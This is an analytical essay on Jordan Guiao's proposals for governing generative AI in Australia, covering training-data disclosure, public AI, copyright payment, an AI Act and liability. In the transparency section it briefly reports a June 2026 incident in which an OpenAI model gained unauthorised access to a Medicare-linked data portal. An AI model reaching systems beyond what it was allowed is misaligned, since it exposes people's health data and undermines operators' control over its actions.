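# Jordan Guiao's case for regulating generative AI in Australia

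## Australia after ChatGPT and Guiao's 2023 call for transparency

Jordan Guiao is an Australian technology policy researcher who has argued since 2023 that Australia should govern generative AI through binding law instead of voluntary guidance. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt. A staff profile from the Australia Institute, a Canberra think tank, lists Guiao's 14 years in digital strategy, including a period as head of social media for Australia's two national public broadcasters, and time in Silicon Valley in 2018–19. Guiao was a research fellow at the institute when they made their 2023 proposals, and later became Director of Responsible Technology at another think tank, Per Capita. They have also written a book about online extremism, *Disconnect*, and two articles for the news site Crikey.

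When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Australia had no AI-specific law. Businesses building or using AI had to follow general laws on privacy, copyright, discrimination and online safety, as well as sector rules such as those for medical devices. The only AI-specific standards were eight ethics principles that the government had published in 2019, and organisations faced no penalty for ignoring them. According to *Australian AI Update*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, Australian AI governance relied on such voluntary measures until July 2026.

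Between 1 June and 4 August 2023, the federal government asked the public whether these arrangements were enough. Its consultation, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", proposed to regulate by risk, leaving low-risk uses alone and placing duties on high-risk ones. High risk meant effects that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) gives the two examples that officials had offered, surgical robots and the real-time decisions of self-driving cars. This approach focuses on what a system does in use, while Guiao's submission, dated July 2023, begins earlier, with the data that companies gather to build it.

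### The five recommendations

Guiao (2023), in *No ‘Responsible AI’ without transparency and accountability*, called for disclosure of training data, privacy law that names AI explicitly, payment to the people whose work and data go into AI, oversight of AI initiatives funded by technology companies, and a moratorium on the most harmful uses. Guiao argued from harms that unregulated digital technology had already caused, including privacy breaches, hate speech, disinformation and monopolistic conduct, and dismissed forecasts of human extinction or an end to scarcity as "little more than hype".

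The disclosure duty would fall on the owners of AI models and products, and Guiao names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. Developers train a generative model on enormous quantities of text, images or other material, which shapes what the model can do. OpenAI, for example, would have to state which datasets it trained on and where it got them. Guiao lists some likely sources, such as BookCorpus, a repository of unpublished book manuscripts, and many news websites and online forums.

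According to Guiao, companies train AI on public posts whose writers don't know this can happen, and on written works whose authors never agreed to it. Guiao says companies also train on material that people assume is private, such as health and financial records, and reuse data that people gave them for other purposes. Guiao's example of such reuse is Google, whose new terms, they write, allowed it to train AI on any data its products captured. The headline of the news report Guiao cites refers only to data scraped from the web.

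Disclosure would let an author, a user or a regulator find out that this had happened, though it would not prevent it. Most other rules about training data depend on somebody finding out. Guiao notes that authors had already sued OpenAI by July 2023, so secrecy does not make enforcement impossible, but plaintiffs have to guess what the training data contained. Guiao says little in the submission about how detailed the disclosure should be. A description such as "publicly available web pages" would be useless, while an index of every page would be close to unreadable and might show competitors how to build a similar model. Guiao complains that neither regulators nor the public can see inside these products, but does not settle whether both should receive the full list. Deciding how much to disclose, and to whom, is most of the difficulty in drafting such a law.

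Guiao wanted the Privacy Act, then under review, to mention AI explicitly and to apply three principles to it: data minimisation, purpose limitation and consent. Data minimisation would limit a company to the data its product needs to work. Purpose limitation would let the company use that data only for the purpose it was collected for. Someone who opens a Gmail account, for example, does not expect Google to train AI on the emails. Under these principles, OpenAI would presumably have to remove personal details that a model could do without, and ask customers before training on their conversations. The principles are meant to prevent people from unknowingly losing control of their personal information.

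Naming AI in the Act would probably change less than it seems to, because the Act already covered businesses that build or use AI. The principles would constrain those businesses more, but data minimisation would be difficult to apply. Models have generally improved with more data, so a developer can always argue that it needs all the data it can get. A workable rule would have to specify who judges that claim.

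Guiao's argument for payment for training data, which was developed further in 2024, also depends on disclosure. In the submission, they called for an investigation into what AI companies had scraped, on what terms, and how it had affected creators.

The accountability recommendation covers only research bodies, training hubs and networks that take money from technology companies. Guiao points to the National AI Centre, then run through the national science agency CSIRO, and describes it as part of a A$1 billion Google investment programme. Guiao wanted a review of the Centre's output and independent oversight of its projects, so that a company could not quietly shape public advice about its own products. An Australian institute funded by OpenAI would face the same scrutiny. As evidence, Guiao writes that Google fired Timnit Gebru, a former leader of its AI ethics team whose research had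 criticised large AI models. Because Gebru was an employee rather than a grant recipient, her case is at best indirect evidence about the Centre. The Australian Government also lists public funding for the Centre of A$8 million from the 2021–22 budget and a further A$21.6 million to expand its remit.

Under the moratorium, the government would draw up a register of the most harmful applications and then suspend them. Guiao suggests including political manipulation with deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video), social scoring that targets particular groups, and the automation of weapons. OpenAI would have to prevent its models from being used for these purposes in Australia. The aim is easy to agree with, but this is the least developed of the five ideas. Guiao does not explain what conditions would have to be met to lift the moratorium, or how Australia would enforce it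 against someone like a propagandist working abroad.

### The argument against voluntary guidance

In 2023, Guiao complained that the many existing AI ethics frameworks, manifestos and pledges had no regulation or oversight behind them. Guiao argued this more fully in May 2024 in Per Capita's *A Public, Australian AI*. One chapter is titled "Regulatory capture", the usual term for a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees.

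Guiao criticises the phrase "Responsible AI", which Google, Microsoft and Meta had all welcomed and the government had echoed in the title of its consultation. One objection is that the phrase treats software as a moral agent. This is not a strong point, since people who speak of responsible lending don't mean that the loan is responsible. Guiao's other objection is stronger: the phrase does not identify who must answer for a failure, whether the engineers, their executives, the business that licenses the software, the one that deploys it, or the user. Guiao writes that "goodwill and guidelines are not enough" if something goes wrong.

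Guiao describes how companies can use this kind of vagueness to their advantage. In ethics washing, a company publishes unenforceable guidelines, which lets it look responsible, carry on as before and avoid legislation. In ethics lobbying, it urges government to let the industry regulate itself. In ethics shopping, it supports the rules that suit it and campaigns against those that do not. A company can also drag out negotiations while it keeps building.

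Industry support for a principle proves very little on its own. A company may back a principle because it imposes no burden, or because the company already complies and wants its rivals to do the same. Nor does support show that a principle is empty, since Guiao's own proposals would not become worthless if OpenAI endorsed them.

The chapter's footnotes are more persuasive than the inference. Per Capita cites two news reports from April 2023. In one, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that AI needs government regulation with consequences. In the other, Google asks Australia to relax its copyright law so that AI can mine websites. In a third report, from that August, large technology companies urge the government to go slow on AI rules. SOMO's *Australia*, part of a series critical of technology lobbying, makes the broader charge that the big firms fought Australian privacy law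 and AI guardrails "every step of the way". This is decent evidence of selective lobbying but not quite of bad faith, because a person can honestly believe both that dangerous models need a regulator and that copyright law is too strict.

It is better to judge a principle by whether a company that broke it would lose anything, and whether an outsider could tell, than by who supports it. The 2019 principles fail the first test because they were designed to be voluntary. Any promise to use data responsibly also fails the second as long as developers keep their training data secret. On this point, Guiao's call for transparency and their attack on voluntary guidance are the same argument.

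The strongest case for voluntary standards mostly concerns firms quite unlike OpenAI. Insurtech Australia, an industry group for insurance technology, told the consultation that it supported "practical guidance and educational initiatives", which it expected to build public trust, raise adoption and encourage lawful and responsible development. Businesses also told the Australian Government that they were struggling to navigate the many existing AI principles and wanted practical steps. Other submissions warned that rules fitted too closely to present technology might not work as intended when the technology changed. A clear checklist may well do more good than a statute for a company that uses AI to screen parcels.

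Voluntary guidance is also quicker. The government commissioned a voluntary AI safety standard in January 2024 and published it on 5 September, less than eight months later. The privacy amendment that became law that December gave organisations two years before its rule on automated decisions took effect. Guiao concedes in the Per Capita report that regulation will "inevitably be slower" than the technology.

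Speed and flexibility help organisations that want to behave well and need to know how. Guiao is concerned with companies that would rather not, and a faster checklist does nothing to restrain them. Rigidity is also less of a problem for disclosure rules than for most kinds of regulation. A duty to say where data came from does not depend on how the model works, so it should become outdated slowly.

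The government's interim response of January 2024 partly matched Guiao's position. It reported broad agreement among submissions that voluntary commitments were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm, but disagreement over the form of the law. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing statutes or add regulatory guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new legislation. This suggests that industry was not united behind self-regulation, although amending existing laws can also be slow and suit industry. The government accepted that existing laws probably did not prevent AI harms, and promised to consider mandatory duties for high-risk uses. Its options for further consultation included "public reporting on data a model is trained on", which is close to Guiao's leading recommendation.

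In the meantime, the government chose voluntary measures and asked the National AI Centre, whose output Guiao had wanted an independent reviewer to check, to write the safety standard with industry. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) later listed the 2023 consultation among several initiatives that "went nowhere". That is a little harsh, because the consultation did produce a standard, but it was another document that companies could ignore.

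### Transparency duties by December 2026

In May 2024 Guiao described the review of the Privacy Act as stalled. The first tranche of amendments received royal assent seven months later, on 10 December 2024, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making*. A new transparency duty starts on 10 December 2026.

The duty covers organisations and agencies under the Privacy Act that use personal information in a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* sets out what the privacy policy must then contain:

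- the kinds of personal information that the programs use;
- the kinds of decisions that the programs make alone;
- the kinds of decisions to which the programs contribute substantially and directly.

The rule's scope is fairly wide. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, reports that under the privacy regulator's guidance, human review of the output does not exempt a decision. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the rule can apply to a decision made after the start date even if the organisation collected the information years earlier.

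A bank that uses an AI model to turn down loan applications will have to disclose in its privacy policy that a program makes such decisions, and what kinds of personal information the program uses, such as income and repayment history. The bank will not have to reveal what the model's developer trained it on, or whether the training data included an applicant's old forum posts. Guiao wanted the companies that own the models to disclose their data sources, whereas the rule applies to the organisation that makes the decision and requires it to disclose kinds of information. The rule covers only personal information, so it does not apply to novels and news articles. It also requires no disclosure for a chatbot that writes essays, if the chatbot makes no decisions about people.

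The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, has issued guidance for developers who train models on personal information. According to JD Supra, the OAIC "strongly encouraged" them to address matters such as accuracy. The Privacy Act still applies, and IDM's *OAIC issues AI guidance for Australian business* reports that the regulator reserves the right to act against careless organisations. But a general power to act over misuse does not replace a duty to publish sources, because the regulator must first learn which sources a developer used.

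Federal agencies have transparency obligations for the AI they use. Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, described research that found many agencies failing to report properly on their compliance, which suggests that disclosure rules can't be relied on without enforcement.

The duties that the government announced on 10 November 2026 will apply to companies developing the most capable models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models, security controls, rapid notification of incidents and significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds continuing disclosures about each developer's safety and security framework. These transparency duties concern how a model behaves and how its developer secures it. The government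 was responding to an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A complete list of OpenAI's training data would not have prevented the incident. None of Guiao's five recommendations in 2023 would have required a company to test a model before release, so the government's plans go further than the submission on this point.

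Australia still has no equivalent duty for training data. The government put forward public reporting of training data as an option in January 2024, but it had not become law by December 2026. In July 2026, the government set up an Office of AI to design and legislate national standards. In *Office of AI*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet promises that these will include "strong copyright protections for Australian creators". Neely expects the legislation in early 2027 and notes that the government has also released a draft of further privacy reforms.

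## Foreign technology firms and the 2024 proposal for public AI

Disclosure and privacy rules would not change who owns AI, an issue Guiao took up in *A Public, Australian AI*, which Per Capita released on 8 May 2024. Guiao argues that over more than a decade, Australians came to depend on private foreign social media platforms for news, disaster information and community consultation. Even the Federal Court showed trials on YouTube. The owners designed these platforms to hold attention and make money, and Guiao blames them for disinformation, weaker journalism, polarisation and falling trust in government. Guiao expects AI to have a larger effect on public life than social media has had, and does not want Australia to repeat the mistake.

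The remedy proposed in 2024 is public AI, meaning AI that Australians own and govern locally, and that serves the public instead of making a profit. This is narrower than sovereign AI, the more common term for AI infrastructure and models that a country owns or controls. A model belonging to a private company in Canberra could be sovereign without being public. Guiao notes that even the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia had urged governments to own the production of their AI, though Nvidia would presumably sell more products if they did.

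The comparison with social media is only partly convincing. People stay on Facebook because everyone they know is there, and a government that wants to reach them has to use it too. A department that uses a model to summarise letters can change supplier more easily. The federal government's own AI platform, GovAI, offers models from several suppliers, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*. But Google and Nvidia are both American, so choosing between them does little to reduce dependence on foreign firms.

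### Evidence of dependence

Guiao cites a CSIRO count of foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. As of 2024, 73% came from the US and 15% from China. An obscure model counts the same as one with millions of users, so these figures are a rough guide to dependence on foreign firms.

The report also describes two incidents, neither of which involved AI. During the 2020 bushfires, satellite images meant to track the fires in real time arrived 24 hours late, which made them useless. They also showed Australia in less detail than the US. In 2022, Microsoft abandoned talks over a top-secret cloud service for the Department of Defence, which disrupted several sensitive projects. An Australian company could also have walked away from those talks, so the satellites are the better example of what can go wrong when another country runs the technology.

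Much stronger evidence came two years later, when Spatial Source's *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026) mentioned that the US government had banned foreign use of Anthropic's best models. Kim and Brown (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, add that OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to organisations that the US government had vetted. Even a short ban would prove that a decision made abroad can cut off Australia's access. But the US government imposed this ban, and the profit motive had little to do with it, so the ban is better evidence for Australian control of AI than for Guiao's preference for not-for-profit ownership.

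Australians use a lot of AI but make little of it. In recent figures reported by Kim and Brown, Australia ranked 24th of 36 countries in a Stanford index of AI development and adoption, but 11th in the world in Microsoft's measure of AI use. According to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026), Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyberintelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were "several leagues ahead" of their competitors.

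### The five proposals

Guiao wants large technology companies to pay more tax on their Australian business, and the government to spend the money on public AI. If the government cannot stop them from minimising tax, Guiao proposes a special levy on the largest AI companies. The report does not give a rate for the levy or define which companies would pay it.

A Public AI Commission would charge AI companies for using Australian data. It would broker agreements with news publishers, artists and the holders of population statistics, and seek payment for works that companies had already used. If OpenAI wanted to train on a newspaper's archive, the Commission might help the publisher negotiate a fee. Guiao does not say whether the publisher could refuse to let OpenAI use the archive. The Commission would also check that AI practices were safe, a role similar to that of the AI Commissioner Guiao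 proposed separately.

Guiao would also require developers to make foundation models, and the datasets behind them, publicly available, especially to universities and researchers. The public service would build AI for community use that does not rely on private platforms, and grants would help charities do the same. For instance, a department might build an assistant that explains disability payments. The openness rule would make this far cheaper, because the department could adapt an existing model instead of training its own.

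### The tax figures

Per Capita reproduces tax office data for 2021–22, as the Sydney Morning Herald had compiled them:

| Company | Total income (A$ million) | Taxable income (A$ million) | Taxable share | Tax payable (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6,296.6 | 400.9 | 6.4% | 120.3 |
| Google Australia | 1,789.1 | 325.9 | 18.2% | 83.3 |
| Facebook Australia | 1,147.3 | 100.6 | 8.8% | 30.2 |

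Guiao concludes that these companies pay a much lower rate of tax than they should. The table cannot establish this, because total income is revenue before costs and companies pay tax on profit. A supermarket's taxable income would also be a small share of its total income. Microsoft owed tax at 30% of its taxable income, the ordinary rate for a large Australian company.

Any avoidance would happen earlier, when the company calculates its costs. For example, an Australian subsidiary might pay an overseas affiliate too much for software, which moves profit out of the country. Someone would have to examine those payments to find out. The sums could be large. If Microsoft's real Australian profit had been, say, 20% of its income, it would have owed about A$378 million in tax, A$258 million more than it did.

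A levy on revenue avoids this problem because a company cannot reduce it by moving profit overseas. As an illustration, a 1% levy (not Guiao's figure) on the A$9.23 billion total income in the table would have raised about A$92 million. But companies that make no profit would also have to pay the levy, and companies may pass it on to Australian customers, including the government.

The levy would raise A$92 million a year, which is not much money in this industry. It would take over twenty years to match a Canadian package that Guiao mentions, worth more than C$2 billion, for domestic AI and safeguards. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) describes one American company's plans to invest more than 200 times the levy's annual yield in Australia. Neither figure is the price of a model, since the Canadian money covers many things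 and Anthropic's plans include data centres. Still, it seems safe to say that the levy could pay for grants, research computing and the adaptation of existing models, but not for a rival to OpenAI.

### Paying for data and giving it away

Two of the proposals conflict, because the Commission would charge for Australian data while the openness rule would make datasets containing it public. A technology firm would not need to buy a novelist's book from the Commission if the book were already in a free dataset. Guiao seems aware of this. He presents payment as a matter for commercial deals and openness as a way to support non-profit research that benefits the whole community "rather than individual rights holders", a phrase to which rights holders might well object.

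The government could reduce the conflict by giving only approved researchers access to the data or by charging commercial users of an open model. Or it could open the models but not the datasets. This would also protect privacy better, because publishing the datasets would spread any personal information in them more widely.

The rule would also be difficult to enforce. OpenAI could leave Australia rather than give away its most valuable models, and the public service would then have nothing to adapt. But some developers publish models voluntarily, so Guiao's public applications do not depend entirely on the rule.

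### Would a public model be good enough?

A public Australian model would almost certainly lag behind the best foreign ones. Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia* gives some idea of the gap. Trellis Data, a private Australian company, says its new model ranks 43rd in the world, but has not named the benchmark. The model is evidence that Australians can build a large system, though by Guiao's definition it is sovereign rather than public.

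How much the lag matters depends on the job. An assistant that explains disability payments needs accurate local information more than it needs the most capable model. The lag matters more in defending a hospital's network, because attackers may be using the best models. Public servants may also ignore the Australian model if they find it frustrating, and the government would then be paying for a public system and several foreign ones.

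Kim and Brown accept that Australia cannot compete on scale. They want trusted open-source models as a back-up, possibly built with Britain and Canada. This is more realistic than replacing foreign AI, and it addresses the problem of a sudden ban. The Tech Policy Design Institute, whose assessment Spatial Source describes, calls the choice between self-sufficiency and dependence a "false binary". It rated Australia's power to shape its own position as very high in medical, environmental and several other kinds of data, and suggested using the country's critical minerals as leverage to secure AI chips. On that assessment, Guiao's plan to charge for data makes better use of Australia's strengths than building models would.

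### Sovereign AI since 2024

Sovereign AI has become official policy, at least in speeches. A Senate committee recommended supporting it in November 2024, according to the International Publishers Association, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke in July 2026 of "building the capability right here". Funding has lagged. International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) reports experts' warnings about limited investment in supercomputing and reliance on foreign cloud platforms.

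Officials told the September inquiry that they wanted American companies to train their models in Australia. Bradshaw said that her agency's access to the most advanced models relied entirely on a digital connection with the US. Chris Crozier, the Department of Defence's chief AI officer, said Defence could not use offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Local hosting would help if the connection failed, but Australia would not own the models, and an American company would presumably still have to obey an American ban. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reported that local technology companies made a similar complaint to a Senate committee in October. They wanted the government to buy from them, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements.

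The government has also made agreements with the foreign companies. On 1 April 2026, it signed the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic agreed to technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and to follow the government's expectations for data centres. The two sides will also explore uses of Anthropic's models in the public service, where Guiao wanted public AI to be used. Anthropic (2026) announced A$3 million in research partnerships at the same time, about a thirtieth of what the illustrative levy would raise in a year.

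The memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. These terms look fairly harmless, but they also mean Australia cannot enforce Anthropic's promises. In *I have always seen myself as ‘progressive’*, Lewis (2026) dismissed such "non-binding MOUs with tech lords" and called for guardrails instead. Peter Lewis co-wrote a 2021 paper on digital public spaces with Guiao, so his assessment is not independent.

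Guiao warned in 2024 that technology companies' investments could give them undue influence over regulation. The memorandum does not mention copyright, but Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on copyright while considering investment, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the Treasurer that same April. Guiao predicted this kind of lobbying, though the article does not prove that it worked.

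### Copyright and payment

In October 2025, the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let AI companies copy works for training without permission. It planned to consider paid collective licensing instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025). Albanese went further in July 2026, saying that no company should train AI on Australian work unless the artist has control, including over the price, and that "anything less, is theft", according to the Digital Creators Coalition (2026).

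Two months later, Senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents that were hard to reconcile with this. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. Under one, an AI company that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material. Under the other, the company would sign deals with industry bodies, which could also license the work of non-members. Both would require creators who wanted to opt out to protect their work digitally.

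In 2024 Guiao complained that companies had neither paid the owners of the material they used for training nor asked their permission. The leaked options would introduce some payment but let training go ahead without individual consent, so a novelist who had never heard of the scheme would be included by default. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders told Albanese that this amounted to the exception he had already rejected.

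There is a serious argument for a compromise. An official from the Attorney-General's Department told the September inquiry that Australian rights holders have very limited control over how AI companies use their work and receive very little payment. She thought training in Australia would give the government more control over compensation. Guiao's Commission would face the same difficulty with a company that trained overseas, unless the law tied payment to selling AI in Australia. The levy already works that way, but its proceeds would go to public AI rather than to the novelist.

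Australia has made foreign technology companies pay before, through the News Media Bargaining Code. Rod Sims, who helped write the code, warned that the government's current proposals could make the country a copyright "tax haven", according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). A parliamentary committee then found that creators must keep control of their work. The music licensing body APRA AMCOS welcomed that finding in its statement *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026). The government had not released a bill by early November, and Asia IP expects a draft in early 2027.

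## The 2024 proposal for an AI Act, an AI Commissioner and clear liability

By mid-2024, Guiao had made proposals about training data, tax and ownership, but had not settled which law should apply when an AI system harms someone, or who should enforce it. The federal government suggested its own answers on 5 September 2024. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, proposed ten legal duties, called mandatory guardrails, for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. A developer builds, trains or adapts an AI system, while a deployer supplies or uses one to provide a product or service. The public had until 4 October to respond (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024), and the department received more than 300 submissions.

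### High-risk AI and the ten guardrails

The government proposed to define high-risk AI by principles. An organisation would consider whether its use of AI could harm a person's human rights, health, safety or legal position, and whether it could harm groups of people or the wider economy, society and environment. It would also consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and may discriminate. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be.

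Organisations with high-risk systems would have to:

1. publish an accountability process that sets out who is responsible for what;
2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. secure the system and check the quality, legality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has generated content;
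7. give affected people a way to complain or challenge a decision;
8. share information about data, models and risks with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance;
10. assess and certify compliance before release, and repeat the assessment periodically.

The third guardrail included a requirement to disclose data sources, which was close to Guiao's main request in 2023. The government did not say whether the public would see this information. The tenth guardrail was potentially weak because the government was considering letting developers assess themselves, which would be an obvious loophole to someone as wary of self-regulation as Guiao.

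The government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* describes the two documents as closely aligned, but the standard applied to AI use generally and carried no penalties. McCosker, Locke and colleagues (2024) noted in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* that the standard's tenth guardrail was for organisations to engage with stakeholders, while the mandatory version required them to certify compliance. A company could therefore follow the standard without having to prove that it had.

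### Three ways to make the guardrails law

Suppose a hospital in Perth screens job applicants with software that a Melbourne vendor built on one of OpenAI's models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out three ways of applying the guardrails to a case like this.

Parliament could add some version of the guardrails to existing laws one at a time, including discrimination, privacy and workplace law. Regulators that businesses already know would enforce them. This would be the least disruptive option. But many existing laws place duties on the organisation that uses AI, so they would apply more easily to a hospital using an AI system than to a developer such as OpenAI. Regulators might also adopt different definitions or give AI a low priority.

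A framework law would solve the problem of definitions by defining high-risk AI and the guardrails once, for the whole economy. However, these provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and the existing regulators would still cover only what they cover now.

The third option was an Australian AI Act, which would place duties directly on developers and create an independent regulator to enforce them. Existing law would take precedence where it already met the Act's standard, so a company selling diagnostic software might still answer to the medical devices regulator. The government warned that the Act could duplicate other laws if Parliament drafted it badly, and that setting up a regulator would take time and money.

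The government modelled this option on a Canadian bill, and wanted Australia's rules to work alongside those of other countries. The argument for alignment weakened in January 2025, when the Canadian bill lapsed and President Trump revoked the American executive order that the government had cited as a precedent for making developers report large training runs. The EU's AI Act remained, but Australia could no longer claim to be joining a broad movement of similar countries.

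### Per Capita's four recommendations

Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), released on 9 October, backed the third option. The published summary names no author, although Guiao had written the think tank's report on public AI five months earlier. Per Capita recommended:

- an Australian AI Act, with an AI Commissioner to regulate the whole economy;
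- a list of the specific activities that count as high-risk;
- similar lists of medium-risk and low-risk activities;
- a clear position on how the law, and liability under it, would apply to AI products already on the market.

The Commissioner would give the hospital's rejected applicants one place to complain. Without a Commissioner, they might first have to work out whether their problem was discrimination, misuse of personal information or a breach of workplace law. More importantly, a Commissioner could examine OpenAI's testing before anyone was rejected. Existing regulators mostly act after harm has occurred, with exceptions such as the regulation of medical devices.

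### Lists and principles

A list would make the hospital's software quick to classify. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and Canada's draft list included recruitment and hiring. The vendor could read the list before writing any code and know it would have to comply.

Under the government's principles, the vendor would reach the same answer in more steps. It would have to ask whether the software could discriminate, how much a rejection matters to an applicant, and how many people the software would assess. These are sensible questions, but the vendor would be answering them about its own product, and it would save a great deal of money by calling that product low-risk. This seems to be the best argument for Per Capita's list, because principles would bring back some of the self-regulation that the guardrails were supposed to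 replace.

Lists lead to different mistakes. A list that covered all AI in employment would include the payroll software. The EU exempts some listed systems, such as AI that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A vendor might then claim an exemption by saying that its software only prepares a shortlist for a human manager. The EU blocks some of these claims by treating any listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk. Somebody still has to decide what counts as profiling, so a list reduces the need for judgement but doesn't remove it.

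Lists work worst for foundation models, which the government called general-purpose models. A manager at the hospital might use ChatGPT both to write a birthday message and to rank nursing applicants. Only the ranking would be on the list, but OpenAI supplies the same model for both and may not know which use the manager intends. Similarly, the University of Sydney thought its own chatbot for university policies could be high-risk if released to students without preparation, but not if used by selected staff who understood its limitations. McCosker and colleagues at Swinburne University preferred principles to a list, especially for general-purpose AI.

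The government proposed treating these models separately and applying the guardrails to all of them, because nobody can foresee every use. It also asked whether to set a threshold based on the computing power used in training instead. Applying the guardrails to every model would be simple but costly. They would cover a small model that a university student had adapted as well as OpenAI's most capable model. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), Ben Brooks objected to this one-size-fits-all approach and wanted obligations tailored to particular systems.

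Per Capita's lists could still govern what the hospital does with a model, while separate rules governed how OpenAI builds it. The lists of medium-risk and low-risk activities, which Per Capita hoped would prevent anyone from putting an activity in the wrong category, are harder to defend. The government had proposed no special duties for medium-risk AI, so a company whose activity was on that list would not know what to do. A complete list of low-risk activities would be endless, covering everything from sorting holiday photographs to predicting the weather. A short list of common safe uses would be more practical and would reassure small businesses that they could ignore the guardrails.

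### Who would be liable?

Suppose the hospital's software gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment, and so rejects many women who took time off to raise children. The proposals paper mentions a similar case, in which Amazon abandoned an AI hiring program that favoured men. Amazon was responsible for its own program, but the hospital's software involves three organisations.

OpenAI might be at fault because its model learned to associate career gaps with poor performance. Or the vendor may have instructed the model to reward continuous employment. The hospital may have rejected everyone below a certain score without having a person review them. All three could have contributed, and each would have a reason to blame the others.

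Guiao's complaint that the phrase "Responsible AI" doesn't specify who must answer for a failure fits this case well. In *Why ‘responsible AI’ has a fundamental flaw*, an October 2023 opinion piece for the news site InnovationAus, Guiao extended the complaint to the "middlemen and intermediaries" between developer and user, such as the hospital's vendor, and objected to standards without clear penalties.

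Guiao was right to want named parties, but a law would also have to set out what each is responsible for. The government proposed to give each duty to the organisation best able to carry it out. OpenAI would test the model and tell the vendor about its limitations, and the hospital would monitor the results and report serious failures. The vendor is harder to classify because it adapts a model to build software, which makes it a developer, and supplies that software to customers, which makes it a deployer. The government acknowledged that the boundary between the two roles was unclear and asked for advice.

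Responsibility also depends on how the vendor gets the model. If the vendor uses the model through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI controls the model and can change it. If the vendor downloads an openly released model, the vendor can alter it, and the original developer may never find out. It would be unfair to hold the two developers equally responsible for the hospital's rejections.

The guardrails would not have settled who must compensate the applicants. They were duties to prevent harm, and a regulator could presumably penalise a company for ignoring them even if nobody was hurt. Compensation would depend on other areas of law, such as contract, negligence and product safety, which the government said it would also need to clarify. An applicant can already complain about the hospital under discrimination law, but it is difficult to prove why software rejected them. The ADM+S Centre's *Australia’s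 official plan for AI safety* explains that AI's complexity and partial autonomy make it hard to attribute liability under existing law.

One remedy is the rebuttable presumption of legal liability recommended by the Human Technology Institute (2024), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney. Under this rule, a court assumes that a party is liable unless that party proves otherwise. The applicant would no longer need to discover what had gone wrong inside the model, and the companies, which have the records, would have to explain it. A careful company might have to pay because it could not explain a model that nobody fully understands, but it is still in a much better position to investigate than a nurse who has received a rejection email.

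### Models already on the market

Per Capita's fourth recommendation concerned "ex-post facto applications and liability". An ex post facto law applies to things people did before it existed. Per Capita noted that many important AI products were already on sale and that companies kept updating them. It asked the government to clarify the position but did not propose a rule in its summary.

Fining OpenAI for not running a test on a model in 2023, when no law required one, would be retrospective punishment, which most people would consider unfair. Requiring it to test the same model from next year would not be retrospective in the same way, since OpenAI could comply or withdraw the model. If the law exempted every existing product, the companies that had moved fastest would gain an advantage over new competitors.

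Updates make the problem harder, because OpenAI might release a model before the law begins and then improve it every few weeks. Requiring a new assessment for each small change would leave little time for other work and might delay security fixes. But if no change required one, OpenAI could gradually replace the whole model and still claim that it was the old product. The government proposed requiring a new assessment whenever a change significantly affected compliance with the guardrails. That test is reasonable for a product that has already passed an assessment, but it does not settle how to treat one that has never been assessed.

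The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems already on the market when their rules begin to apply are generally exempt, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have a later deadline to make the systems they use comply.

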